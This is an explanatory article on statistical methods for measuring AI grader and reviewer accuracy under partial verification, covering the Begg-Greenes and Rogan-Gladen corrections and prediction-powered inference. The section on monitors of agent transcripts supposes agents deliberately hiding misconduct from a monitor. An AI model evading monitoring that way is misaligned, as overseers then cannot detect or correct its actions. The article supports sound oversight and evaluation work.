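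Whether models make the same errors seems to depend more on similar ability than on a shared developer, though the experiment doesn't establish the cause. The errors of leading models had a correlation of only about 0.07 with those of small open-weight models. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, the effective number of votes doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. But independent judges are useful only if they are also reasonably accurate, and small models make more mistakes. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel was the most accurate.

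### Choosing a method

A staged panel is usually worth the expense for a few dozen very important outputs. Experts can follow an argument nobody anticipated, as First Proof's referees did when a system solved a problem by a different route from the human proof. A fixed rule suits a benchmark that many teams will run for years, provided its checks rarely raise false alarms or the evaluators have measured how often they do. Latent class models are most believable when the checks work in quite different ways, because a test suite, a human reviewer and a language model are less likely to fail on the same outputs than three language models are.

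For large sets of outputs, evaluators who rely on a rule or a model should still have experts mark a random sample. Kohli's estimate of the effective number of votes stabilised after about 200 items, which suggests roughly how large the sample should be. The sample shows which checks fail together and whether the error rates from a latent class model are close to those the experts find. If they aren't, the experts' figures deserve more trust.

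A large panel of language models is harder to justify once an evaluator has a sample of trusted labels. In Kohli's study, the best single model did about as well as the panel of nine on one dataset and better on the others. Finding the best model requires trusted labels, but so does checking that the panel works. An evaluator who has those labels can often do as well as a panel by picking one good grader and correcting its known errors.

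## Checking only some of the outputs

A random sample of expert verdicts can correct many easier checks, but in practice experts often check only some cases, mainly those a first test flagged. Medical researchers call this partial verification. Analysing only the checked cases as though they were all the cases causes partial verification bias.

*Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013) gives an extreme example. It describes a study of 1,366 children who had all had their appendix removed. The study reported pain in the lower right abdomen in 96% of those with appendicitis and 95% of those without it. The pain looks useless as a sign of appendicitis in these figures because children without it hardly ever had surgery, so the study left most of them out.

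### Counting only the checked cases

The AI code reviewer from the earlier sections has a true sensitivity of 0.80 and a true specificity of 0.90, and it flagged 240 of 1,000 changes. Suppose experts who never make mistakes check most of the flagged changes and a few of the others.

| | Changes | Checked | Found faulty | Found sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 240 | 216 | 144 | 72 |
| Not flagged | 760 | 76 | 4 | 72 |

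An evaluator who ignores the unchecked changes gets a sensitivity of 144 out of 148, or 0.97, and a specificity of 72 out of 144, or 0.50. The reviewer seems to catch almost every fault but to pass only half of the sound code.

The cause is that the experts checked nine in ten flagged changes but only one in ten unflagged ones. The faults that the AI missed are all among the unflagged changes, so most of them go uncounted and measured sensitivity rises. Most of the sound changes that it correctly passed also go uncounted, so measured specificity falls. Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023), in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, say the bias runs in this direction whenever positive cases are more likely to get the reference test.

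The positive predictive value is 144 out of 216, or 0.67, and the negative predictive value is 72 out of 76, or 0.95. Both match the full table because each is calculated from a single row, and within a row the checked changes are representative of the unchecked ones.

The errors can be just as large in practice. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) studies algorithms that search electronic health records for patients with a particular condition. Hospitals typically validate these algorithms by having clinicians read the charts of every patient the algorithm flags, and few or none of the others. Across 162 simulated scenarios, counting only the charts clinicians had read raised estimated sensitivity by 0.129 on average and lowered estimated specificity by 0.381.

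### The Begg and Greenes correction

In 1983 Begg and Greenes published a correction that needs only the table above. It assumes that the unchecked changes in each row contain the same share of faults as the checked ones, and uses that share to fill in the full table.

1. Flagged and faulty: 240 × 144/216 = 160
2. Flagged and sound: 240 × 72/216 = 80
3. Not flagged and faulty: 760 × 4/76 = 40
4. Not flagged and sound: 760 × 72/76 = 720
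5. Sensitivity: 160 / (160 + 40) = 0.80
6. Specificity: 720 / (720 + 80) = 0.90

Both true values come back. In general, if *n*₁ cases are positive on the index test and *n*₀ are negative, and the checked cases in each group contain a share *d*₁ or *d*₀ with the target condition, then

sensitivity = *n*₁*d*₁ / (*n*₁*d*₁ + *n*₀*d*₀)

specificity = *n*₀(1 − *d*₀) / [*n*₀(1 − *d*₀) + *n*₁(1 − *d*₁)]

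*Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* applies the method to 2,688 patients who had a heart scan for coronary artery disease. Only 471 of them went on to have angiography, an invasive examination of the arteries that served as the reference standard. Among those 471, the scan had a sensitivity of 0.975 and a specificity of 0.144. After correction, sensitivity fell to 0.819 and specificity rose to 0.592.

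### How much rests on four faulty changes

Step 3 counts each faulty change that the experts found among the unflagged changes as ten, so four become 40. Small chance differences in which changes were sampled can therefore have a large effect on the estimate.

| Faults found among the 76 | Estimated faults missed | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.80 |
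| 6 | 60 | 0.73 |
| 8 | 80 | 0.67 |

The experts could easily have found two or six instead of four. Although they checked 292 changes, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is wide, from about 0.62 to 0.91. The interval for specificity is much narrower, from 0.89 to 0.91, because a difference of 40 changes has little effect when nearly all of the 760 are sound.

The heart-scan figures are just as fragile. Only 44 patients with a negative scan had angiography, and five of them had the disease. Each of the five stands for about 29 patients, and the interval for the corrected sensitivity runs from 0.68 to 0.93.

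Tang and colleagues showed this with real records from a cohort of breast cancer patients. Clinicians had read every chart, so the researchers knew that an algorithm for detecting recurrence within three years had a true sensitivity of 0.630. To simulate checking only some of the charts, they drew 500 random samples of 125 patients from those the algorithm had not flagged, and used each sample to correct the estimated sensitivity. The corrected estimates were close to the truth on average, but 95% of them fell between 0.45 and 0.87. The algorithm had missed about 40 recurrences among nearly 2,400 patients, so a typical sample contained only two of them.

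An evaluator who finds no faults in a sample of the unflagged changes shouldn't report a sensitivity of 1.00. Tang and colleagues give an exact upper limit for this case, which is the largest number of missed faults that would still leave at least a 2.5% chance of drawing a sample with none. For a sample of 76 from 760 unflagged changes, the limit is 34. If the experts have also checked every flagged change and confirmed 160 faults, sensitivity could be as low as 160 out of 194, or 0.82.

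### When the flag isn't the only reason for checking

The correction assumes that, among changes with the same flag, the experts were as likely to check a faulty change as a sound one. Statisticians call the unchecked verdicts "missing at random" when this holds. The assumption is safe if a computer picked the 76 changes randomly, but probably not if the experts chose them.

Sometimes the other reasons for checking are recorded. Suppose the experts checked large changes more often than small ones. They checked one in four of the 160 large unflagged changes and found seven faults among 40, and they checked one in twelve of the 600 small ones and found one fault among 50. Pooling the two groups gives eight faults in 90, which implies 68 missed faults and a sensitivity of 0.70. But each fault found in a large change represents four missed faults, and each one found in a small change represents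 twelve, so the better estimate is 7 × 4 + 1 × 12 = 40 missed faults and a sensitivity of 0.80.

Inverse-probability weighting weights each checked output by one divided by its probability of being checked. In the simpler example, the weights are 1.11 for flagged changes and 10 for the others, and the result is the same as Begg and Greenes's. The method works best when the evaluators set the probabilities themselves. Otherwise they have to estimate them, usually with a regression on whatever they recorded about each output. Very small probabilities also cause trouble, because a single fault in a change that had a one-in-a-hundred chance of being checked counts as a hundred faults.

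Multiple imputation predicts the missing verdicts instead. The evaluator fits a statistical model to the checked changes to predict faults from the flag, the size of the change, the files it touches and any other recorded details. The evaluator then draws a verdict at random for each unchecked change, using the model's predicted probabilities, and repeats this to produce many completed tables. The final estimate of sensitivity is the average across the tables. The spread of the estimates between tables shows how much uncertainty the missing verdicts add.

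In *Anticipating missing reference standard data when planning diagnostic accuracy studies*, Naaktgeboren, de Groot and colleagues (2016) prefer imputation to weighting when several factors influenced who got checked. Stahlmann and colleagues report that imputation is also more robust in small samples and when a large share of verdicts is missing. On the heart-scan data, imputation gave a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.59. These are close to the Begg and Greenes figures, as expected, since both methods used only the scan result.

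Neither method helps if the experts chose which changes to check based on something that nobody recorded. An experienced programmer may open an unflagged change because it looks odd. Faults would then be more common among the checked changes than among the unchecked ones, and the correction would overstate the number missed. If the experts instead put off the most complicated changes, the correction could understate that number. De Groot and colleagues point out that it's impossible to tell from the data whether this has happened, because the necessary information is missing.

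Evaluators can try several assumptions and report how much the answer changes. In one version of the correction, they can assume different values for how much more likely the experts were to check a faulty unflagged change than a sound one.

| Chance of checking a faulty unflagged change, compared with a sound one | Estimated faults missed | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Half as likely | 76 | 0.68 |
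| Equally likely | 40 | 0.80 |
| Twice as likely | 21 | 0.89 |

People who know how the experts chose can judge which row is believable. A program that allowed for this kind of dependence in the heart-scan data estimated the sensitivity at 0.71 and the specificity at 0.64. It also raised the estimated positive predictive value from 0.46 to 0.66, so even the predictive values are reliable only if the assumption holds.

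The most cautious option is to treat every unchecked output first as faulty and then as sound. For the code reviewer, this allows any sensitivity from 0.17 to 0.98. Naaktgeboren and colleagues describe a use for even a range this wide. If no set of missing verdicts could make the uncorrected sensitivity and specificity both true, the checked cases were not a random selection. The code reviewer's figures can't both be true, because a sensitivity of 0.97 would mean that the AI missed at most four faults. Specificity would then have to be at least 0.89, but the uncorrected figure is 0.50.

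### The elbow test, and two reference standards in one table

Researchers often give the remaining patients a cheaper test. This is called differential verification, and it causes bias when researchers pool the two sets of results as if they came from the same test.

Appelboam, Reuben and colleagues, in *Elbow extension test to rule out elbow fracture*, studied 1,740 people with injured elbows in five English emergency departments. Patients were asked to straighten both arms, and the 1,138 who couldn't fully straighten the injured one tested positive. Nearly half of them had a fracture. The researchers hoped the other 602 could safely skip the radiograph. Adults in that group were supposed to go home, be interviewed by telephone seven to ten days later, and come back for a radiograph if they reported problems. For children, the clinician decided whether to take a radiograph straight away.

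The published negative predictive value, which combines two groups, was 97.2%, so fewer than three in a hundred people who could straighten their arm had a fracture.

| Patients with a negative test | Number | Fractures found | Share without a fracture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiograph at the first visit | 181 | 14 | 92.3% |
| Telephone follow-up, radiograph only if recalled | 417 | 3 | 99.3% |
| Combined | 598 | 17 | 97.2% |

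De Groot and colleagues treated the telephone patients as unchecked and used the 181 radiographs to correct the estimate. This lowered the negative predictive value to below 97%, the minimum they considered desirable. Applying the Begg and Greenes formula to the published counts gives the 92.3% in the table and implies about 47 fractures among the 602, instead of 17. Assuming everyone with a positive test had a radiograph, the correction also lowers the test's sensitivity from 96.8% to about 92%.

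The correction depends on which patients got those 181 radiographs. Fifty-eight were adults X-rayed in breach of the protocol, mostly because temporary staff had misunderstood it or didn't know about it. These adults were fairly close to a random sample, and two had fractures, which gives a negative predictive value of 97%. The other 123 were children whom clinicians had chosen, presumably because their elbows looked worrying, and 12 had fractures. The 92.3% is therefore probably too low for the whole group. The published 97.2% may still be too high, since a telephone call would not detect a small crack that healed without treatment.

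Whether such a crack matters depends on the purpose of the test. Only two of the 17 patients with a fracture needed different treatment. A doctor who wants to know whether a patient will recover at home may learn more from the telephone call than from the radiograph, just as follow-up can be more relevant than tissue samples in appendicitis. De Groot and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each reference standard. If the test result alone determines which standard a patient gets, Naaktgeboren and colleagues suggest reporting only the predictive values, because each value then refers to a single standard. *Adjusting for differential-verification bias in diagnostic-accuracy studies* (2011) uses the elbow data to demonstrate a statistical model that allows for errors in both standards, but the researcher has to supply beliefs about how accurate each standard is.

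The direction of the bias depends on the condition. Kohn and colleagues explain that the bias raises both sensitivity and specificity when some cases clear up by themselves. A patient with a mild case counts as a true positive if the test leads to an immediate examination, and as a true negative if the test misses the case and it then clears up. When the disease becomes detectable only later, both sensitivity and specificity fall.

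Software teams do the same when experts review the changes an AI flags and the team relies on bug reports for the rest. Suppose the AI flags 160 of 200 faulty changes, and within six months users report only 10 of the 40 it missed. If the team counts the other 30 as sound, sensitivity appears to be 160 out of 170, or 0.94, instead of 0.80. A team that cares only about user complaints could reasonably ignore those 30, since many of them may never trouble anyone. But it should then judge the flagged changes by complaints as well, and it can't if the experts have already fixed them.

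### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* that the company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had been given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, said about 45% of the papers came with machine-checkable proof code.

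These figures look like the inputs to a success rate, and we can calculate some rates from them. The decision to publish counts as the flag, and the target condition is that the mathematics is correct.

| Question | What the figures allow |
|---|---|
| On what share of the problems did OpenAI publish a solution or progress? | About 9% (372 of 4,000) |
| What share of the problems did the model fully solve? | Unknown, because the 372 include partial progress |
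| What share of the manuscripts turned out wrong within a day? | 0.4% (3 of 722) |
| What share of the manuscripts is correct? | Somewhere between about 45% and 99.6% |
| How many correct results did OpenAI leave out? | Unknown |

The 0.4% is only a minimum for the share of papers with errors. Nobody could have refereed 722 research papers in a day, so most had not been read carefully when OpenAI withdrew the three. Calculating an error rate would require the number of manuscripts that someone had checked carefully, including those found to be correct.

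The bounds in the fourth row treat the roughly 325 papers with proof code as correct, assuming that the code covers each paper's main result. Of the other 400 or so, three are known to be wrong, and the bounds allow the rest to be either right or wrong. Narrowing the range with Begg and Greenes's method, which assumes that the unchecked papers resemble the checked ones, would be a bad mistake here. The method requires that a paper's chance of being checked not depend on whether it is correct, but a proof checker accepts only correct proofs, so a wrong paper could never have joined the checked group. The method would therefore estimate that all the other papers are correct too.

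Calling all 722 papers "verified" would also be differential verification, because software has checked some of them line by line and the rest depend on whoever reads them. Errors will keep turning up in the second group as mathematicians read it, probably first in the subjects with the most readers. A low error count in an obscure subject may only mean that few people have read the papers.

The more than 3,600 problems on which OpenAI published nothing correspond to the unflagged changes. Without checking some of those attempts, nobody can say how often the selection process discarded a correct proof. Google DeepMind's study of Erdős's problems has a similar gap because human experts graded the candidates that its AI filter accepted but not the ones it rejected.

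A modest sample would answer most of these questions. Referees could read 100 randomly chosen papers from those without proof code. If 10% were wrong, they could estimate that share to within about five percentage points. First Proof's referees spent roughly a day and a half of expert time on each solution, so 100 papers would take about 150 days at that pace. A second sample, from the unpublished attempts, would take less work if most of them fail in obvious ways.

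### Monitors that choose what people read

Companies that run AI agents often have another model monitor the agents' transcripts, and people read the ones it flags. Suppose a monitor flags 200 of 100,000 transcripts and readers confirm that 50 show real misconduct. The positive predictive value is 0.25 but, as with the code changes, the sensitivity can't be calculated from the flagged transcripts alone.

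The monitor's sensitivity is one third if it failed to flag another 100 transcripts with misconduct, and under 5% if it failed to flag another 1,000. The team sees the same 50 confirmed cases either way. A drop in confirmed cases after an update to the agents is also ambiguous, because the new agents may behave better or may misbehave in ways the monitor doesn't detect.

Reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts avoids this problem even if an agent is deliberately hiding from the monitor, as long as human readers can recognise the misconduct. But misconduct is rare, so a small sample can miss it. If readers go through 1,000 unflagged transcripts and find nothing, up to about 0.3% of all the unflagged transcripts could still show misconduct. That is 300 transcripts, so the monitor's sensitivity could be as low as 50 out of 350, or 0.14. The team could still rule out the case with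 1,000 misses.

### Fixing the probabilities in advance

The safest remedy is to choose at random which outputs to check. Before anyone sees a verdict, the evaluator decides what share of each kind of output the experts will check, and a computer draws the sample. Every output must have some chance of selection, including those that the AI or the monitor considers fine. The evaluator then knows the exact weights for the correction and doesn't have to guess at the experts' habits. Naaktgeboren and colleagues cite a study of visual screening for cervical cancer in which a random sample of the women in whom the examiner saw nothing abnormal got the full examination with biopsies.

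Random sampling removes selection bias, but the bias returns if an expert swaps a difficult case for an easier one. It also returns if a team checks only failures, as in the audits of answer keys that looked only at the answers marked wrong. If the experts can't reach a verdict on some of the sampled outputs, the evaluator should report how many and calculate the result twice, first counting them all as correct and then counting them all as incorrect.

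The table compares plans for dividing the checks among the 1,000 code changes. All but the first use 292 checks, as in the original example. The intervals are what an evaluator could typically expect if the true sensitivity is 0.80 and the true positive predictive value is 0.67.

| Flagged changes checked | Unflagged changes checked | 95% interval for sensitivity | 95% interval for positive predictive value |
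|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 0 | none (anything from 0.17 to 1.00) | exact |
| 240 | 52 | 0.57 to 0.92 | exact |
| 216 | 76 | 0.62 to 0.91 | 0.65 to 0.69 |
| 146 | 146 | 0.68 to 0.88 | 0.62 to 0.71 |
| 70 | 222 | 0.71 to 0.87 | 0.57 to 0.75 |

The last plan checks both groups in proportion to their size, as a simple random sample would on average. It gives the best estimate of sensitivity in the table, and moving more checks to the unflagged changes would hardly improve it. In many teams, though, people have to read every flagged change anyway to fix the faults, so they only have to decide how many unflagged changes to check as well. To estimate sensitivity to within ten points either way, the team would need to check about 144 unflagged changes. To estimate it to within five points, they would need to check about 367, nearly half of the unflagged changes.

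Tang and colleagues provide formulas for this kind of planning, using a rough guess at the number of misses. They also tested a more elaborate plan in which clinicians first read a small random sample of charts. If the misses seemed to cluster among patients with higher predicted risk, the clinicians then read mostly those patients' charts. In simulations with strong clustering, this reduced the typical error by only about 4%. It didn't consistently help on the real cancer records, partly because a small initial sample contains too few misses to show where they cluster.

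Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result for language models in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*. They grouped GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice questions by the model's stated confidence and simulated human checks on a random sample from each group. The stated confidence doesn't have to be accurate, because it is only used to group the answers. With 200 checks, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 2.46 percentage points when each group got checks in proportion to its size, 2.41 with the best possible allocation, and 4.56 when every group got the same number. Equal allocation did worse because checks went to confidence levels that the model hardly ever used.

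A plain random sample of 200 from the 8,000 questions would have a typical error of about 2.8 points. Sorting by confidence therefore reduced the error by about as much as 50 extra checks would have, a small but useful gain, while dividing the checks equally was much worse than not sorting. An evaluator without good information about where the errors are loses little by drawing a simple random sample within each of the flagged and unflagged groups.

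Sorting can help much more when failures are rare and the evaluator knows roughly where they are. Suppose the monitor also gives each transcript a suspicion score, and 80 of the 100 missed cases are among the 2,000 unflagged transcripts with the highest scores. A simple random sample of 1,000 transcripts would estimate the number of missed cases with a standard error of about 100, as large as the number itself. Reading 220 from the suspicious group and 780 from the rest would cut that to about 56. Most of the reading still goes to the unsuspicious transcripts because there are so many of them that even a few missed cases in the sample would change the estimated total.

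Sometimes people confirm some of a model's good outputs and leave the rest unlabelled, so evaluators have approvals but no rejections. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, warn that counting the unlabelled outputs as bad introduces severe bias, since many of them are good outputs that nobody checked. They worked with pairs of answers in which a language model had chosen the better one. Their method uses numerical representations of the text to compare each unlabelled pair with pairs judged by people, and reverses the model's choice when the pair looks too different from the human-approved ones.

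Zhang and colleagues report that this brought the model's choices closer to people's preferences. Their guarantee that it works assumes that good choices resemble one another and that bad ones are clearly different, but approvals alone can't confirm the second assumption. Approvals can't supply a success rate either. Suppose people have approved 60 of 1,000 outputs. If they came across a tenth of all the good ones, 600 are good, but if they came across a fifth, only 300 are. To find out which, someone has to check a few dozen of the other 940 at random and record both the good and the bad ones.

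## Correcting scores from an automatic grader

When a language model grades a system's outputs, people can also grade a random sample of them, called the calibration sample. The evaluator can use this sample to estimate how often the grader is wrong and correct the system's score. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most pipelines either treat the grader's verdicts as the truth or use rough fixes, such as combining verdicts from several prompts, instead of modelling the grader's errors.

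### From the raw score to the true accuracy

The grader in the first section, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, gave a raw score of 0.60 to a system that is right half the time. If another system gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, the grader accepts 540 right answers and 120 wrong ones, for a raw score of 0.66. The two systems' raw scores therefore differ by six points, although their true accuracies differ by ten.

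The earlier formula for the raw score *p*, with θ for the true accuracy, *q*₁ for the grader's sensitivity and *q*₀ for its specificity, can be rearranged as

*p* = (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)θ + (1 − *q*₀)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the example, a raw score of 0.60 becomes 0.30/0.60 = 0.50, and a raw score of 0.66 becomes 0.36/0.60 = 0.60.

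The denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, is called Youden's index, or *J*. It equals the share of right answers the grader accepts (90%) minus the share of wrong answers it accepts (30%), which is 0.6 here. When a system's true accuracy rises by ten points, its raw score rises by ten times *J*, or six points.

Raw scores are too high for weak systems because those systems give the grader many wrong answers to accept by mistake. They are too low for strong systems, which give it many right answers to reject by mistake. The two kinds of error balance when

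θ = (1 − *q*₀) / (2 − *q*₀ − *q*₁) = 0.30/0.40 = 0.75

At that accuracy, out of 1,000 answers the grader accepts 75 wrong ones and rejects 75 right ones. These errors cancel out, so the raw score is correct even though 150 verdicts are wrong. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a grader checked whether recommended items were in a catalogue. It made eight errors in one direction and 16 in the other, which partly cancelled out and shifted the measured rate by only four percentage points.

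### How many human labels the correction needs

The corrected score is uncertain partly because the grader has marked a limited number of outputs, and partly because people have marked only enough to estimate its error rates roughly. The standard error combines these:

standard error = √[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + θ² *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁ ] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

Here *n* is the number of outputs that have only the grader's verdict, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of wrong and right answers in the calibration sample. The three terms under the root come from the raw score, the specificity and the sensitivity. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the corrected score. For small samples, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* adds two imaginary verdicts, one correct and one incorrect, when estimating each error rate, and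 adjusts the raw score similarly.

Suppose the raw score is 0.60 on 1,000 outputs, and the calibration sample contains 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. The corrected estimate of the true accuracy is 0.50, with an interval from about 0.40 to 0.60. An evaluator who ignored the grader's errors would report an interval from 0.57 to 0.63, which excludes the corrected estimate. Having the grader mark a million more outputs would narrow the corrected interval only to about 0.41 to 0.59, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels.

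*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* says that about 200 calibration labels give an interval less than 0.1 wide for this grader when the raw score is 0.30. By the paper's formula, 100 labels of each kind give a width of about 0.13 and 200 of each kind give just under 0.1, so an evaluator should plan on 200 of each. This case is also unusually easy, because a raw score of 0.30 means the system gets nothing right, and the part of the interval below zero doesn't count toward its width. At a raw score of 0.60, an interval 0.1 wide takes about 640 labels.

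The paper also suggests marking about ten right and ten wrong answers first, then using the results to decide how many more of each to collect. For a system that is right 90% of the time, the best split of 200 labels is about 171 right answers and 29 wrong ones. With unlimited grader verdicts, this gives a margin of 7.3 points, compared with 8.9 for an equal split. But evaluators don't know which answers are right until someone marks them, and a plain random sample would give a margin of 7.4 points with about 180 right answers and 20 wrong ones. The improvement from a special split is therefore rarely large enough to justify the extra work.

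The people marking the sample shouldn't see the grader's verdicts. In the catalogue study, the labelling form displayed them, which may have made people more likely to agree with the grader. The grader's model and prompt must also stay the same between calibration and scoring. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) found that changing the balance of accepted and rejected examples in a grader's prompt could inflate scores but not lower them. The experiment used only one combination of system and grader, but it shows how a small prompt edit could invalidate the measured error rates.

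Calibration must also match the number the evaluator plans to report. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) adjusted graders' scores for AI work to match workers' average ratings. The averages then agreed almost exactly, but estimates of the share of acceptable work based on those scores were typically off by 10.7 percentage points. Calibrating the acceptance rate directly removed nearly all of that error.

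### Why a weak grader makes the correction unstable

A grader that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate has a *J* of zero. It gives every system the same raw score on average, so no formula can recover a system's accuracy from that score. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.55, *J* is 0.10, and a one-point error in the raw score becomes a ten-point error in the corrected score.

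The correction can produce an impossible negative accuracy if the raw score is lower than the estimated share of wrong answers that the grader accepts. On one of the catalogues in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the specificity estimate came from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. A negative result shows that the calibration sample is too small or that the grader's behaviour has changed, so replacing it with zero would wrongly present it as a measurement.

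### Prediction-powered inference

In 2023 Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed another method, prediction-powered inference, which doesn't require the grader's sensitivity or specificity. It averages the grader's verdicts on the outputs that people haven't marked, then adds the average difference between the human and grader verdicts (human minus grader) on the calibration sample.

Suppose a system produces 1,200 outputs. The grader marks them all, and people mark a random 200. In that sample, people accept 104 (0.52) and the grader accepts 122 (0.61), including 94 of the 104 that people accept. On the other 1,000 outputs, the grader's average is 0.60. The estimate is

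0.60 + (0.52 − 0.61) = 0.51

The grader was nine points too generous on the sample, so the evaluator takes nine points off its score for the rest.

The same estimate can be written as the human average plus an adjustment:

estimate = human average + λ × (grader's average on the rest − grader's average on the sample)

This estimator is prediction-powered inference when λ = 1 and uses only the human labels when λ = 0. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that λ = 1/*J* gives the Rogan and Gladen correction. PPI++, a tuned version of prediction-powered inference, chooses the λ that should make the estimate most precise.

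| Method | λ | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 0.52 | 0.45 to 0.59 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.46 to 0.57 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1 | 0.51 | 0.44 to 0.58 |
| Rogan and Gladen | 1.63 | 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.60 |

The calibration sample shows why a weight of 1.63 is too high here. People accepted 77% of the outputs that the grader accepted and 13% of those it rejected, so one extra acceptance by the grader corresponds to about 0.64 more right answers. The tuned λ is a little lower than 0.64 because the grader's average on the other 1,000 outputs also varies by chance.

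*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference is always more precise than the Rogan and Gladen correction unless the grader is perfect, and that tuning improves it further. The paper tested the methods on people's preferences between pairs of AI models, using about 40 to 50 human labels per pair. The 90% intervals from the tuned method were 0.27 to 0.30 wide on average. Those from the Rogan and Gladen correction were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which is almost useless for a number that must lie between 0 and 1.

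The table below shows how the gap depends on the grader. It gives 95% margins of error, in percentage points, for a system that is right half the time, with human labels for 200 randomly chosen answers and unlimited grader verdicts.

| Grader's sensitivity and specificity | Rogan and Gladen | Prediction-powered inference | Tuned version | Human labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | ±3.4 | ±3.1 | ±3.0 | ±6.9 |
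| 0.90 | ±5.2 | ±4.4 | ±4.2 | ±6.9 |
| 0.80 | ±9.2 | ±6.2 | ±5.5 | ±6.9 |
| 0.70 | ±16 | ±7.6 | ±6.4 | ±6.9 |
| 0.60 | ±34 | ±8.8 | ±6.8 | ±6.9 |

As the grader gets worse, the tuned method relies on it less, and its estimate gets close to the one from the human labels alone. Rogan and Gladen's method instead divides by a smaller and smaller *J*.

### When the mix of right and wrong answers changes

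*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* favours Rogan and Gladen's correction because calibration samples often don't come from the outputs being evaluated. People may have marked the samples months earlier or chosen them to study the grader's mistakes, and the share of correct answers in them may differ from the share in the outputs being evaluated.

Suppose the team reuses its 200 labels for a later batch of easier questions, on which the system is right 80% of the time. If the grader behaves as before, it accepts 78% of the answers. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the nine-point overestimate from the earlier batch and gives 0.69. The tuned version is worse, at 0.61, because it stays closer to the average of the old human labels. Rogan and Gladen's formula gives the correct 0.80 because it uses the grader's sensitivity and specificity, which haven't changed in this example.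 The grader's average overestimate has changed because it depends on the mix of right and wrong answers.

The two papers address different questions. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* assumes a random sample of the outputs under evaluation, and leaves changes between the calibration and test data to future work. With a fresh random sample, there are no such changes, and the case for prediction-powered inference is strong. With old labels, Rogan and Gladen's method is the better choice, but only if the grader's error rates have stayed the same.

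### Reusing a calibration sample for another model

That condition often fails when the labels come from a different model's outputs. Suppose an old version of a system is right half the time and has a raw score of 0.60. A new version is also right half the time, but its wrong answers are more convincing, so the grader's specificity falls from 0.70 to 0.60 and the raw score rises to 0.65. If the evaluator corrects the new score with the old error rates, the estimate is 0.35/0.60 = 0.58. The raw score has risen by five points and the corrected score by eight, although the system's accuracy has not changed.

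In general, the error from using another model's calibration sample is

error = [θ × (change in sensitivity) − (1 − θ) × (change in specificity)] / *J*

where *J* comes from the old sample. A weak grader therefore magnifies any change in its behaviour.

Fiedler found a severe case in biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The grader, Mistral Large, received a model's reasoning without its final answer and judged whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. It accepted 99% of the sound answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 75% of those from Gemma 3, and it was poor at rejecting wrong answers from either model.

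| Method | Gemma 3's lead over Qwen 2.5, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan and Gladen, calibrated on Qwen only | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan and Gladen, calibrated on each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, calibrated on each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting with Qwen's calibration sample made a wrong conclusion look much more certain. Separate samples removed the false certainty, but Rogan and Gladen's interval was then too wide to be useful. The tuned method put the right model ahead but exaggerated its lead, and its interval missed the true value. Fiedler advises doubting every estimate when a grader is this poor.

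Checking whether *J* differs between the models gives some warning. In biology, *J* clearly differed. In mathematics, the difference could have been due to chance, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero, when the models' true accuracies were only 0.3 points apart. A check on a small number of answers can easily miss a change that matters. With 50 wrong answers, the margin of error for a specificity of 0.70 is about 13 points, so an evaluator might not notice the ten-point fall in the invented example.

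More capable agents may be harder to grade. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026), three language models judged code written by 35 AI agents for 250 problems from SWE-bench Verified. The graders saw the problem and the code but not the test results. One grader, GPT-6 Sol, accepted between 2% and 69% of an agent's failed fixes, depending on the agent. On the same problems, all three graders tended to accept more failed fixes from agents that solved more problems overall, with an average correlation of 0.82.

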